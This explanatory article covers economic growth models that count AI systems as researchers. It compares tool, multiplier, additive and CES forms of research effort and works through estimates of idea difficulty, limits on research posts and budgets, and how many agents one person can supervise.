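# AI systems as research workers in economic growth models

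## Why growth models count researchers

Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In most modern growth models, that rise comes from new ideas, and the flow of new ideas depends on how many people are looking for them. Some recent models also count AI systems as researchers, but they keep the older equations, and much of what they predict depends on parameters that economists already disputed when the models counted only human researchers.

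In this literature, an idea is a design or a set of instructions for getting more out of existing things. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use one at once, unlike a machine or an hour of work. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates this with a car factory. A firm that builds a second plant needs more workers and machines, but the same blueprints and assembly-line principle serve both plants. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) describes technology as nonrival but partially excludable. A patent owner can keep others from using a design, at least for a while, so firms have a reason to pay for research.

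The absolute number of researchers matters in these models because ideas are nonrival. If doubling the workers and machines doubles output, doubling them and also improving the designs more than doubles it. Output per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person, and each extra researcher adds to the stock that everyone uses.

### The idea production function

The equation at the centre of these models gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and existing knowledge. Up to a constant that sets the units, it is

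dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by the productivity it makes possible, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per unit of time. R is research effort, which in the older models is the number of researchers.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce at λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% at λ = 0.5, because some of them pursue the same discoveries. This is usually called the "stepping-on-toes" effect (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*).

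Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, R^λ A^(−β), where β is idea difficulty. A 1% larger stock of ideas therefore lowers the growth rate from a given research effort by about β%. Existing ideas help researchers find new ones (economists call this standing on the shoulders of giants), but nobody can discover them a second time (fishing out). At β = 1 these effects cancel, and a researcher adds the same amount to the stock each year however much people already know. Above 1, fishing out is the stronger effect, and the yearly addition shrinks as the stock grows. Between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more than earlier ones did, but the growth rate still falls because the addition rises more slowly than the stock. Many papers write the exponent on A in the original equation as φ, so β = 1−φ.

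### Romer's constant growth and Jones's correction

In Romer's model, λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate of A is proportional to R. A constant number of researchers sustains constant growth forever, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate.

The historical record does not fit this model. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the US economy has grown at an average of about 2% a year for two centuries while its research spending has risen enormously. Romer had considered whether a larger stock of knowledge makes discovery harder, and saw no recent evidence that it does. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones took the steady growth rate itself as evidence that it does, and proposed a version of the model with β above zero.

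That one change alters what sustains growth. With β above zero and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate R^λ A^(−β) sinks towards zero as A rises. It can stay constant only if R^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β, in other words if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Hence

long-run growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / β

An economy in this condition is on a balanced growth path, where output and consumption grow at the same constant rate. The share of workers in research cannot rise forever, so on this path the number of researchers grows no faster than the labour force. A subsidy that moves more people into research raises the level of A permanently, but its effect on the growth rate is temporary. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, while population growth from outside the model sets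 its long-run rate.

In the opposite case, explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising and output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. If β = −1 and research effort is constant, the equation can be scaled to dA/dt = A². The growth rate then equals A, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Real output cannot become infinite, so the equation must omit some limit that would take effect before that date. Some economists use "explosive growth" more loosely. Almeida and colleagues, for example, apply it to growth in world output of 30% a year or more.

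Growth need not be steady. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate in industrial countries for about two hundred years, but that the global rate has risen over the past five centuries.

### The dispute over idea difficulty

The best-known estimate of β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. They tracked research productivity for the whole US economy and for particular industries, products and firms, and found that it fell nearly everywhere. Keeping computer-chip density doubling at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers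 as in the early 1970s. A summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that, for the economy as a whole, research effort had risen more than twentyfold since 1930 and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Bloom said the country had roughly maintained its growth only by deciding to "throw more and more scientists at it".

Almeida and colleagues report an economy-wide φ of −2.1, which corresponds to β = 3.1. This figure comes from solving the balanced-growth formula for φ with λ = 1. According to the Stanford summary, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.3% a year, to hold growth steady. Dividing by 3.1 gives growth in A of about 1.7% a year.

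This method attributes the whole gap between research effort and productivity growth to the difficulty of ideas, so anything else that slows growth ends up in β too. *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023) puts the yearly fall in research productivity at 5.2% in Germany and 23.8% in China. Chinese and German researchers can draw on much the same stock of published knowledge, so a difference that large can hardly come from the difficulty of ideas alone.

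Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute much of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. The share of the US labour force in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s, mostly because far more people go to college, and if the most able went into research first, the newcomers lower the average. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. For example, researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that the marginal researcher is weaker than the average one. In their model, average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. A head count therefore overstates how much research effort has grown, and a smaller β can explain the historical data.

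The dilution also stops once the research share stops rising, so it should not lower long-run forecasts. Removing it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85 in the formula. That would reduce a β of 3.1 to about 1.7.

In a later appendix to the same paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence from patents. They find that, adjusting for grant year, inventors who first obtained a patent in the 2010s receive far fewer citations than those who first obtained one in the 1980s. They warn that differences in experience could explain part of this gap.

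Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, go further and reject the mechanism. They estimated the idea production function on data from US firms and found that a larger knowledge stock raises the output of new knowledge. Almeida and colleagues give the paper's estimates of φ as 1.02 to 1.24, which puts β between −0.02 and −0.24. Taken literally for a whole economy, that range would make growth explosive even with a fixed number of researchers. No such acceleration has occurred, and Klüppel and Knott find that research productivity still declines each year after they account for knowledge and research labour. They look for the cause in how firms organise their research. If they are right, the decline is real but firms could reverse it, which they could not do if the cause were that ideas are being used up.

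Fort and colleagues linked patents to Census Bureau records for all US private employers from 1977 to 2021 and studied separately how research spending turns into patents and how patents turn into growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 1%, its patent grants rose by about 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% in the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker held steady or strengthened, but the part of growth that patents do not explain weakened.

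Rising patents per dollar are hard to reconcile with β above 1 if a patent counts as one unit of A. They are compatible with any β between 0 and 1, a range in which each researcher finds more than earlier researchers did but growth still slows. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter, and their estimates are not causal.

Both sides of this dispute accept the basic pattern. Fort and colleagues reproduce it in their own data, where research inputs have tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. A β of 3.1 is a fair summary of how much extra research has accompanied steady growth in the United States. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if research effort rose suddenly and nothing else changed, which is the scenario in models with AI researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the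 Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, concludes that if growth is slow because good ideas spread poorly between firms, or because of regulation or an ageing population, a large increase in AI-generated ideas would not necessarily produce a productivity boom.

### What a β of 3.1 implies

If λ = 1, β = 3.1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the long-run growth rate of A is 1%/3.1, or about 0.3% a year. With β at 1.7, the value that allows for the falling ability of researchers, it would be about 0.6%.

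If the number of researchers jumped tenfold overnight and then kept growing at 1% a year as before, growth in A would also jump tenfold, from 0.32% to 3.2% a year. But further growth gets harder as A rises. After ten years, growth would be down to about 1.7%, and A would be about 22% above the path it would otherwise have followed. After fifty years, growth would be about 0.7% and the gap 63%. Eventually growth would return to 0.32%, and A would settle at 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times its old path. In Romer's model, the same jump would make growth ten times as fast permanently.

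Duplication affects how quickly A approaches its new path more than how high that path is. The record of steady growth fixes only the ratio of β to λ, so lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 means halving β as well. The tenfold jump then raises growth only 3.2-fold at first and A takes longer to approach its new path, but that path is still 2.1 times the old one.

### People and machines

Recent US growth of around 2% a year is far above the rate implied by the long-run formula. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes the difference to rising education, a better allocation of resources, and a growing share of effort going into research worldwide, none of which can continue indefinitely. Almeida and colleagues report that, in his accounting, population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2%. Even that contribution may not last, because fertility in rich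 countries is already below replacement. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that in standard models a shrinking population brings stagnating living standards.

This rests on a difference between two kinds of input. Capital is accumulable because an economy can save part of its output and turn it into more machines, which produce more output to save from. Labour is non-accumulable because output does not determine how fast it grows. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that uses both. If machines cannot easily replace workers, each added machine raises output by less, and the scarce labour eventually limits output. If machines can replace workers, saving alone can keep output growing exponentially, even with a constant population and no new technology.

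Suppose research effort, R, rose by k% for each 1% rise in productivity, A. The exponent on A in the idea production function would then be 1 − β + λk, and growth would become explosive once λk exceeded β. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, research effort would have to rise by more than 3.1% for every 1% gain in productivity. Human researchers don't provide this feedback because higher output does not produce more people, though it can buy more machines.

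## Tool, multiplier or additional worker

Machines provide that feedback only if more of them means more research effort. Economists have written this relationship in three ways. With H for human researchers, V for virtual researchers and ψ for AI effectiveness (the research output of one virtual researcher relative to one human), they are:

- AI as a tool: R = (1+ψ)H
- AI as a multiplier: R = H^a V^b
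- AI as an additional worker: R = H + ψV

Each version of R goes into the same idea production function. The exponents a and b are positive constants. The tool equation has no separate count of AI systems, so in that equation ψ is the proportion by which AI raises each person's output.

### Tools and workers

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, call AI a "meta technology", a technology for producing new knowledge, and compare it to the microscope. In their model, researchers find new ideas by combining old ones. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the knowledge a researcher can draw on, and most combinations are worthless. AI helps the researcher find relevant knowledge and predict which combinations are worth testing, as when software picks out promising compounds for a drug developer. Their equations are more elaborate than (1+ψ)H,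 but the main property is the same in both: human researchers make every discovery, and AI changes how much each of them finds.

A tool of fixed quality affects growth like a one-time jump in the number of researchers, so it speeds up growth only temporarily. If the tool doubles every researcher's output (ψ = 1), with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, A settles at about 1.25 times its old path.

The additional-worker equation counts AI as part of the research workforce. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) suppose that an AI can perfectly replace a human AI researcher. They divide the computing power available for running it, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, by the amount one copy needs, and add the resulting number of copies to the number of humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technology as a whole in much the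 same way, using a standard idea production function (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4) in which AI increases the number of effective researchers.

The tool is a special case of the additional worker. If every human researcher has exactly one virtual assistant, then V = H, and H + ψV becomes (1+ψ)H. With 100 humans and ψ = 0.5, both equations give R = 150. The results differ when V no longer equals H. If a laboratory runs 900 virtual researchers and still employs 100 people, the worker equation gives R = 550, while the tool equation still gives 150 because each assistant needs its own human to assist.

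The important difference, then, is whether V can grow without H. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, builds two scenarios on this difference, with human population growth limiting AI's contribution in only one of them. Calling AI a "tool" can obscure which case applies. If each person can direct ten assistants, then a hundred, then ten thousand, V is growing without H, and the worker equation describes the laboratory better even though a human is nominally in charge. R can also grow faster than the population if a tool keeps improving, since 5% annual growth in 1+ψ raises R as fast as 5% annual growth in the number of people. Whether ψ can keep rising is a separate question from how AI enters R.

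### The multiplier and the problem of zero

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) derives the multiplier form from a model in which a firm has to complete a range of research tasks. AI does a fixed share of them, humans do the rest, and research effort is the geometric average of the work done on each task. R is then proportional to H^a V^b, where a is the share of tasks that humans do and b is the share that AI does. If each does half, doubling V raises R by 41%.

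The three equations give different results when one input is zero. Without humans, R is zero in the tool and multiplier forms but ψV in the worker form, so research continues only in the worker form. Without AI, the tool and worker forms both reduce to R = H, the research effort in older growth models. The multiplier form gives zero, which would mean that research produced no new ideas before AI existed.

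In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, research falls to zero without AI because humans never take over the tasks assigned to it, so those tasks stay undone. This may fairly describe a laboratory that has reorganised around AI, but it cannot describe the move from research without AI to research with it.

For that purpose, V in the multiplier form has to be an index of AI's contribution that equals 1 when there is no AI. It cannot be a headcount, because the headcount before AI is zero. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, suggests treating the AI term as a distinct class of workers, yet removes AI from the equation by setting the exponent b to zero rather than the number of workers. When V is an index, the multiplier form is close to the tool form, and the two equations are identical if a = 1 and V^b = 1+ψ.

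If V grows without limit, the multiplier still differs from a tool of fixed quality because R also grows without limit, though more slowly than V. At b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in V raises R tenfold. In the worker form, R eventually grows in proportion to V.

### The CES function

Economists often avoid choosing between a sum and a product by using a function that contains both. The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, is

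R = [a H^ρ + (1−a)(ψV)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The function raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. As σ becomes very large, ρ approaches 1 and R becomes a weighted sum, which is the worker form. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and R becomes the product H^a (ψV)^(1−a), which is the multiplier form. As σ approaches 0, R becomes the smaller of the two inputs, so extra virtual researchers add nothing unless there are people to match them.

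The elasticity determines how the value of one input changes as the other becomes plentiful. With equal weights and ψ = 1, one extra human raises R by as much as (V/H)^(1/σ) extra virtual researchers. With nine virtual researchers for every human, an extra human is worth one extra virtual researcher if the two are perfect substitutes, three at σ = 2, nine at σ = 1 and 81 at σ = 0.5.

*Perfect substitutes* means that this rate of exchange never changes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) analyses the same limiting case for the production of goods. At a given wage, each unit of AI displaces a fixed amount of labour, however much AI is already in use. Adding AI lowers both the wage and the rental price of AI, because each unit competes with every other unit as well as with people.

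The table below uses equal weights and ψ = 1, so R equals 100 when there are 100 humans and 100 virtual researchers. The additive row is therefore half of H + V, and the constant in the idea production function absorbs the factor of one half.

| Elasticity of substitution | H = 100, V = 0 | H = 0, V = 900 | H = 100, V = 900 | H = 100, V = 10,000 | H = 100, V without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
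| Perfect substitutes | 50 | 450 | 500 | 5,050 | no limit |
| σ = 2 | 25 | 225 | 400 | 3,025 | no limit |
| σ = 1 (multiplier) | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 | no limit |
| σ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 198 | 200 |

Going from 100 to 900 virtual researchers multiplies R by five if they are perfect substitutes for humans, but by only 1.8 if σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, R can never exceed 200, and 900 virtual researchers bring it to 90% of that. There is a ceiling for every σ below 1, but it rises steeply as σ approaches 1. It is eight times the number of humans at σ = 0.75 and 512 times at σ = 0.9, so an economy with σ = 0.9 might behave for decades as if it had no ceiling.

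The multiplier's problem with zero also arises in any CES function with σ of 1 or below, because R is zero when V is zero. Such a function also needs an index, or it has to start from a date when AI is already part of research.

Long-run growth depends on σ. Suppose the number of humans grows at 1% a year and the number of virtual researchers at 20%, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 as before. If they are perfect substitutes, virtual researchers eventually make up nearly all of R, so R grows at almost 20% a year and A at about 6.5%. In the multiplier form with equal weights, R grows at 10.5% and A at 3.4%. At σ = 0.5, growth in R eventually falls to that of the human workforce, and A grows at 0.3% a year, as it would without AI. At σ = 2, A's long-run growth rate is 6.5%, the same as for perfect substitutes, so imperfect substitution alone does not reduce long-run growth in this example as long as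 σ is above 1.

The two inputs that σ refers to differ between papers. In the table, they are humans and virtual researchers. Whitfill and Wu treat those two as perfect substitutes and use a CES function to combine the resulting research labour with the computing power for experiments. In their model, unlimited virtual researchers can still run into a ceiling, caused by a shortage of computing power rather than of people. An estimate of σ for one pair of inputs provides little information about σ for the other.

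### The case for adding them up

There is no agreed way to represent AI's contribution to research in growth models. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) sort most existing models into those in which AI makes humans work faster and those in which it supplies "more human-sized robots". They suggest that these could describe an early and a late stage of the same process, and that neither quite fits the present, when AI systems contribute to research on their own without replacing researchers. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a model of AI research with seven other economists. In a note on the model (METR, 2026), they name the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress as its most uncertain relationship.

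Much of the work that predicts very fast growth nevertheless uses the additive form, which needs three premises:

1. An AI system can do every task that research requires.
2. Copies are interchangeable, so that the ten-thousandth adds as much research effort as the first.
3. Quantity makes up for quality, so that if one virtual researcher is half as good as a human, two of them are as good as one.

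If all three hold, a virtual researcher is always worth ψ humans, and R = H + ψV follows.

Those who use the form seldom defend the premise about tasks. Whitfill and Wu suppose it is true and ask what would follow. Sytsma assumes perfect substitution in goods production to obtain a strong upper bound. Both uses are legitimate, but neither is evidence that the premise is true.

The premise is also stronger than it needs to be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks and shows that simple addition can be exactly right even when only humans can do some of them. Humans concentrate on those tasks, and nothing is lost as long as there are enough humans to cover them. If 100 humans work alongside AI worth another 900, humans supply 10% of all effort, so R equals the full 1,000 when AI can do at least 90% of the tasks. If AI can do less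 than that, human labour is in short supply and R follows a CES function instead. The condition becomes more demanding as AI becomes more plentiful. With AI worth 9,900 humans, AI would have to be able to do 99% of the tasks.

Wages offer a rough check on whether a laboratory has reached this point. If a laboratory could run a virtual researcher with ψ = 1 for $50,000 a year, and the two were perfect substitutes, it would have no reason to pay a human more than that for the same work. Staff growth also suggests that laboratories have not reached this point, though it is weaker evidence. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Ho and Whitfill (2025) that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. A company might hire that fast because its AI systems cannot yet do what the new staff do, or because it lacks the computing power to run enough of them. In either case, it does not yet have an unlimited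 supply of perfect substitutes.

### Whether a second copy adds as much as the first

Copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to have the same ideas. The idea production function has an exponent for duplicated research, λ, but it applies to R as a whole. This implies that two copies duplicate each other's work no more often than two people who trained in different countries, which is hard to believe unless somebody gives the copies different tasks.

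Some indirect evidence suggests that shared AI systems narrow research. In a study of scientific papers summarised by Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The narrowing was small compared with the increase in papers, but these were human scientists using similar software. A research force made up mostly of copies of the same AI system might cover an even narrower range of topics.

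Cunningham and Shetty have a different reason for doubting that copies add up. They compare research to picking apples from a tree when the robot can reach only the lower branches. Some discoveries are within the AI's reach and the others are not, however long it searches. If q is the share within its reach, then

share still undiscovered = q e^(−h−v) + (1−q) e^(−h)

where h and v are the amounts of searching that humans and AI have done, each adjusted for speed. AI effort, v, appears only in the first term, so unlimited AI effort leaves the second untouched.

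Suppose a week of human work finds 39% of all possible discoveries. The AI can reach only 40% of them but searches that part eight times as fast as a human, so its first week also finds 39%. A week of AI work and a week of human work together find 63%, the same as two weeks of human work. These results fit ψ = 1, but two weeks of AI work alone find only 40%, because the AI finds nearly everything it can reach in the first week.

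If AI and human researchers are perfect substitutes, a laboratory should spend its whole budget on whichever costs less per unit of effort. In the apple-picking model, it should spend the first part of the budget on AI and the rest on humans. With the numbers above and equal costs per week, it should switch to humans after buying about 0.4 of an AI week.

The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from attempts to make AI programs run or train faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent working alone on such a problem contributes the equivalent of about a week of professional work before it stalls, though they put it at about a month in another passage. One of their cases is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, a new training method developed by human researchers, cut the time by 21%, while two changes contributed by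 AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Those two changes were standard techniques, such as replacing slow loops with calls to a faster library.

Both estimates are loose, as Cunningham and Shetty say, and AI systems have become considerably more capable since March 2026. In their model, a more capable system has a larger q and can make a new round of discoveries. If new systems arrive often enough, progress could look smooth even though each system soon runs out of things to find. But the gains would then come from better systems, and running more copies of an existing one would add little.

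### Whether quantity can replace quality

The standard model measures research effort in a single unit, so enough researchers of low productivity can replace any researcher of high productivity. Tadepalli objects to this premise, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much stronger one.

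The objection applies to the other forms as well as the sum. In H + ψV, H^a (ψV)^b and the CES function, AI effectiveness ψ and the number of AI systems V appear only as the product ψV, so halving ψ and doubling V leaves R unchanged. A low σ limits how far AI can replace humans, but a thousand virtual researchers still count for as much as a hundred that are ten times as effective.

The older models make the same assumption when they add up human researchers. Even Ekerdt and Wu, who correct for the falling ability of the average researcher, do so by reducing the amount of effort that a given number of people supply. The assumption is tolerable for a large national workforce whose mix of abilities changes slowly, but it is much riskier for virtual researchers, whose number could rise a thousandfold in a few years while their ability stayed the same.

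How much the objection matters depends on why the weaker researcher fails. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of solving a problem that an expert would almost certainly solve. If 300 students try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%, so the students can replace the expert as long as somebody can recognise the right answer among their attempts. If each student's chance is zero, because the problem requires an idea that no student would have, adding more students doesn't help. The upper branches in the apple-picking model represent problems of this kind.

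One of Cunningham and Shetty's examples shows how many attempts can make up for a low success rate. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days experimenting with the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 worth keeping, which together gave an improvement of about 11%. Karpathy said that the changes were real but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". A success rate of 3% was good enough because each test took about five minutes and gave a clear result. In a field where one test takes a year, researchers with that success rate would be of little use, however many there were.

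The best reply to Tadepalli is that the additive form does not have to assume weak AI. Whitfill and Wu apply it only once a system exists that can replace a human AI researcher. If that system is as good as Radford, the comparison with students no longer applies, and the AI's great advantage is that a company could run a thousand copies of it, when it could not hire a thousand people of Radford's ability. The copies might still duplicate each other's work, but that is an objection to treating them as interchangeable rather than to their quality.

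Tadepalli's model also keeps part of the assumption, because it treats doing a task better and doing it more cheaply as equivalent. He acknowledges that his own criticism still applies here, but considers the equivalence more acceptable within a single task than across research as a whole. That seems right for tasks such as writing and testing code, where several cheap attempts can often match one good one. It is less convincing for choosing what to investigate, because a poor choice can waste all the work that follows.

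The reply justifies the additive form for AI that matches strong researchers, but not for the period before that. During that period, ψ = 0.1 can mean two things. A virtual researcher may need ten attempts, or ten times as long, to do what a human does, in which case a thousand of them are worth a hundred humans. Or it may be able to solve only a tenth of the problems a human can, in which case a thousand of them will solve that same tenth very quickly and then stop. Comparing one AI system with one human gives the same figure in both cases. Telling them apart requires running many copies on the same set of problems and seeing whether the number of solutions keeps rising.

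## A fixed number of research posts

A laboratory that takes on virtual researchers may keep all its people or replace some of them. If it can support only a certain number of researchers in total, each virtual researcher takes a human's place. Tritsaris expresses this as

H + V = R̄

where R̄ is the number of research posts. It is a headcount, unlike effective research effort, R. With s as the virtual share, V = sR̄ and H = (1−s)R̄, so raising s from 10% to 30% in a laboratory with 100 posts means replacing 20 people.

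The constraint accompanies an equation for the growth of knowledge. With A as the stock of ideas, it is

dA/dt = ζ H^α V^ξ A^(1−β)

ζ is a constant for the productivity of research. A 1% rise in the number of humans raises the flow of ideas by α%, and a 1% rise in the number of virtual researchers raises it by ξ%. This is the multiplier form with duplication already included in the exponents, so α = λa and ξ = λb. The baseline value of both is 0.4.

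In the original equation, a single symbol stands for both the effectiveness of AI and the number of virtual researchers. Tritsaris writes down the headcount constraint but then drops it. In the rest of the paper, humans and AI are two independent inputs that are multiplied together.

A good reason to drop the fixed number of posts is that V has to be an index rather than a headcount if the multiplier form is to cover the period before AI. An index cannot occupy a post or be added to a number of people. But laboratories do face limits on how many researchers they can support, and the best mix of humans and AI depends heavily on the kind of limit.

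### Dividing 100 posts

If humans and AI are perfect substitutes, R = H + ψV. Substituting the constraint gives

R = R̄ [1 + (ψ−1)s]

Research effort is linear in s, so it is best to fill every post with humans if AI effectiveness, ψ, is below 1, and with virtual researchers if it is above 1. With 100 posts and ψ = 0.9, an all-human laboratory supplies 100 units of research effort and an all-AI laboratory supplies 90. If ψ rises to 1.1, the laboratory should replace all its human researchers, but this raises research effort by only 10%.

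The multiplier form favours a mixture. Giving one human's post to a virtual researcher reduces the human workforce by a fraction 1/H, which lowers the flow of ideas by α/H. It also enlarges the virtual workforce by 1/V, which raises the flow by ξ/V. The split is best when the two effects are equal, so V/H = ξ/α and

best virtual share = ξ/(ξ+α)

With both exponents at the baseline of 0.4, this share is one half. H^0.4 V^0.4 is 22.9 with 50 human and 50 virtual researchers, and 15.2 with 90 of one and 10 of the other.

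AI effectiveness does not appear in the formula. Replacing V with ψV multiplies the flow of ideas by ψ^ξ at every split, so doubling ψ raises the flow by 32% and leaves the best split where it was. This is a peculiarity of the multiplier form. In a CES function with equal weights, the best ratio of virtual to human researchers is ψ^(σ−1), which gives these virtual shares:

| Elasticity of substitution | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 | ψ = 4 |
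|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | any | 100% | 100% |
| σ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| σ = 1 (multiplier) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| σ = 0.5 | 59% | 50% | 41% | 33% |

When σ is below 1, a laboratory should give AI fewer posts as the AI becomes more effective. Human effort is the scarce input in this case, and the laboratory can get the same contribution from fewer virtual researchers and give the spare posts to people. AI effectiveness alone therefore doesn't determine how many people a laboratory should replace.

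### Without the constraint

Without the limit on posts, a laboratory can keep its 100 humans and add 1,000 virtual researchers. H^0.4 V^0.4 is then 100, or 4.4 times the best result with 100 posts. Part of the gain comes from adding virtual researchers without removing humans, since 100 of each already gives 39.8. The rest comes from the tenfold increase in V.

The constraint also generously assumes that a laboratory can fill any post with a human. If 1,100 posts could be divided freely, the best split would be 550 of each, which gives 156. But a laboratory with 100 humans and 1,000 virtual researchers may be unable to find another 450 people. Tadepalli avoids this assumption by giving an AI developer two separate fixed stocks, one of human researchers and one of computing power for running AI. The developer assigns both to tasks to maximize research, and running another copy of the AI never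 takes away a human post.

Dropping the constraint matters most for long-run growth. In the multiplier form, the long-run growth rate of A is

(α × growth rate of H + ξ × growth rate of V) / β

If the number of posts grows by 1% a year and the split stays at its best value, H and V both grow by 1% and the numerator is 0.8%. If instead H grows by 1% and V by 20%, the numerator is 8.4%, so A grows 10.5 times as fast whatever the value of β. With a fixed number of posts and a fixed ψ, research effort cannot rise above a maximum, and growth in A falls towards zero as it does with a fixed number of human researchers.

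### A budget instead of a headcount

A limit on posts implies that a human and a virtual researcher use up the same amount of whatever is scarce. Usually the scarce thing is money, and they do not cost the same. If a human costs w a year, a virtual researcher costs p and the laboratory has B to spend, the constraint becomes

wH + pV = B

The headcount constraint is the special case in which p = w.

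Suppose a human researcher costs $200,000, a virtual researcher costs $20,000 and the budget is $20 million, enough for 100 people. If the two are perfect substitutes, the laboratory should spend everything on AI as soon as ψ exceeds p/w, which is 0.1. At ψ = 0.5, it could run 1,000 virtual researchers and get 500 units of research effort instead of 100. If it were limited to 100 posts, it would fill them all with humans, because a virtual researcher would provide only half as much research effort per post.

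In the multiplier form, ξ/(ξ+α) becomes the best share of spending rather than of posts. The virtual share of the headcount then depends on relative cost:

s = ξw / (ξw + αp)

With both exponents at 0.4, half the budget pays for 50 humans and the other half for 500 virtual researchers, so the virtual share s is 91% and H^0.4 V^0.4 is 57. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the laboratory runs 5,000 virtual researchers and still employs 50 people. The share rises to 99% and H^0.4 V^0.4 to 144. The virtual share can therefore reach 99% while human employment stays the same, so the share alone is a poor measure of how many people AI has displaced.

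*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses the same product form for scientists and computing power, and its model implies that the stock of computing power will grow faster than the number of scientists. It acknowledges that the best plan might involve larger investments in scientists if they are harder to replace than this form assumes. For example, under a CES function with σ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, the laboratory should spend only 24% of its budget on AI at the original prices and employ 76 people. When AI becomes ten times cheaper, the AI share should fall to 9% and the number of people should rise to 91.

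Actual spending varies too much for a single split to describe it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, AI would account for 13% of the combined cost at the median and 64% at the 90th percentile. The company's own costs are probably lower than its customer prices, which would reduce both shares.

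### How many agents one person can supervise

With a large enough budget and cheap enough AI, a laboratory can afford far more virtual researchers than its staff can direct. Suppose each human can supervise at most k of them. In the additive form, once every human has k agents,

R = (1 + ψk)H

This is the tool equation with ψk in place of ψ. If k = 5 and ψ = 0.5, a hundred humans can supply at most 350 units of research effort, and a 501st agent adds nothing. With k and ψ constant, R grows only as fast as H, so long-run growth again depends on the number of humans.

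Once the limit on supervision binds, making AI cheaper increases the number of people worth hiring. At the prices above, one human with five agents costs $300,000, so $20 million pays for about 67 such teams and R is 233. If AI became almost free, the same money would pay for nearly 100 teams and R would approach 350. Without the limit, if humans and AI were perfect substitutes, the laboratory would employ no people once AI was cheap enough.

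The equation is optimistic about supervisors' time, because it counts each of them as a full-time researcher as well. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, make supervision a full-time job. In their model, workers attempt problems and pass on the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". If a worker solves a fraction z of problems alone and each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, one solver can support n workers, where

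h × n × (1−z) = 1

In this model, n has the same role as k. Suppose answering a request takes a tenth as long as attempting a problem. A solver can then support 20 agents if they solve half their problems alone, 100 if they solve 90%, or 1,000 if they solve 99%. A supervision limit therefore depends on how often AI needs help, and it can rise very quickly as AI becomes more reliable.

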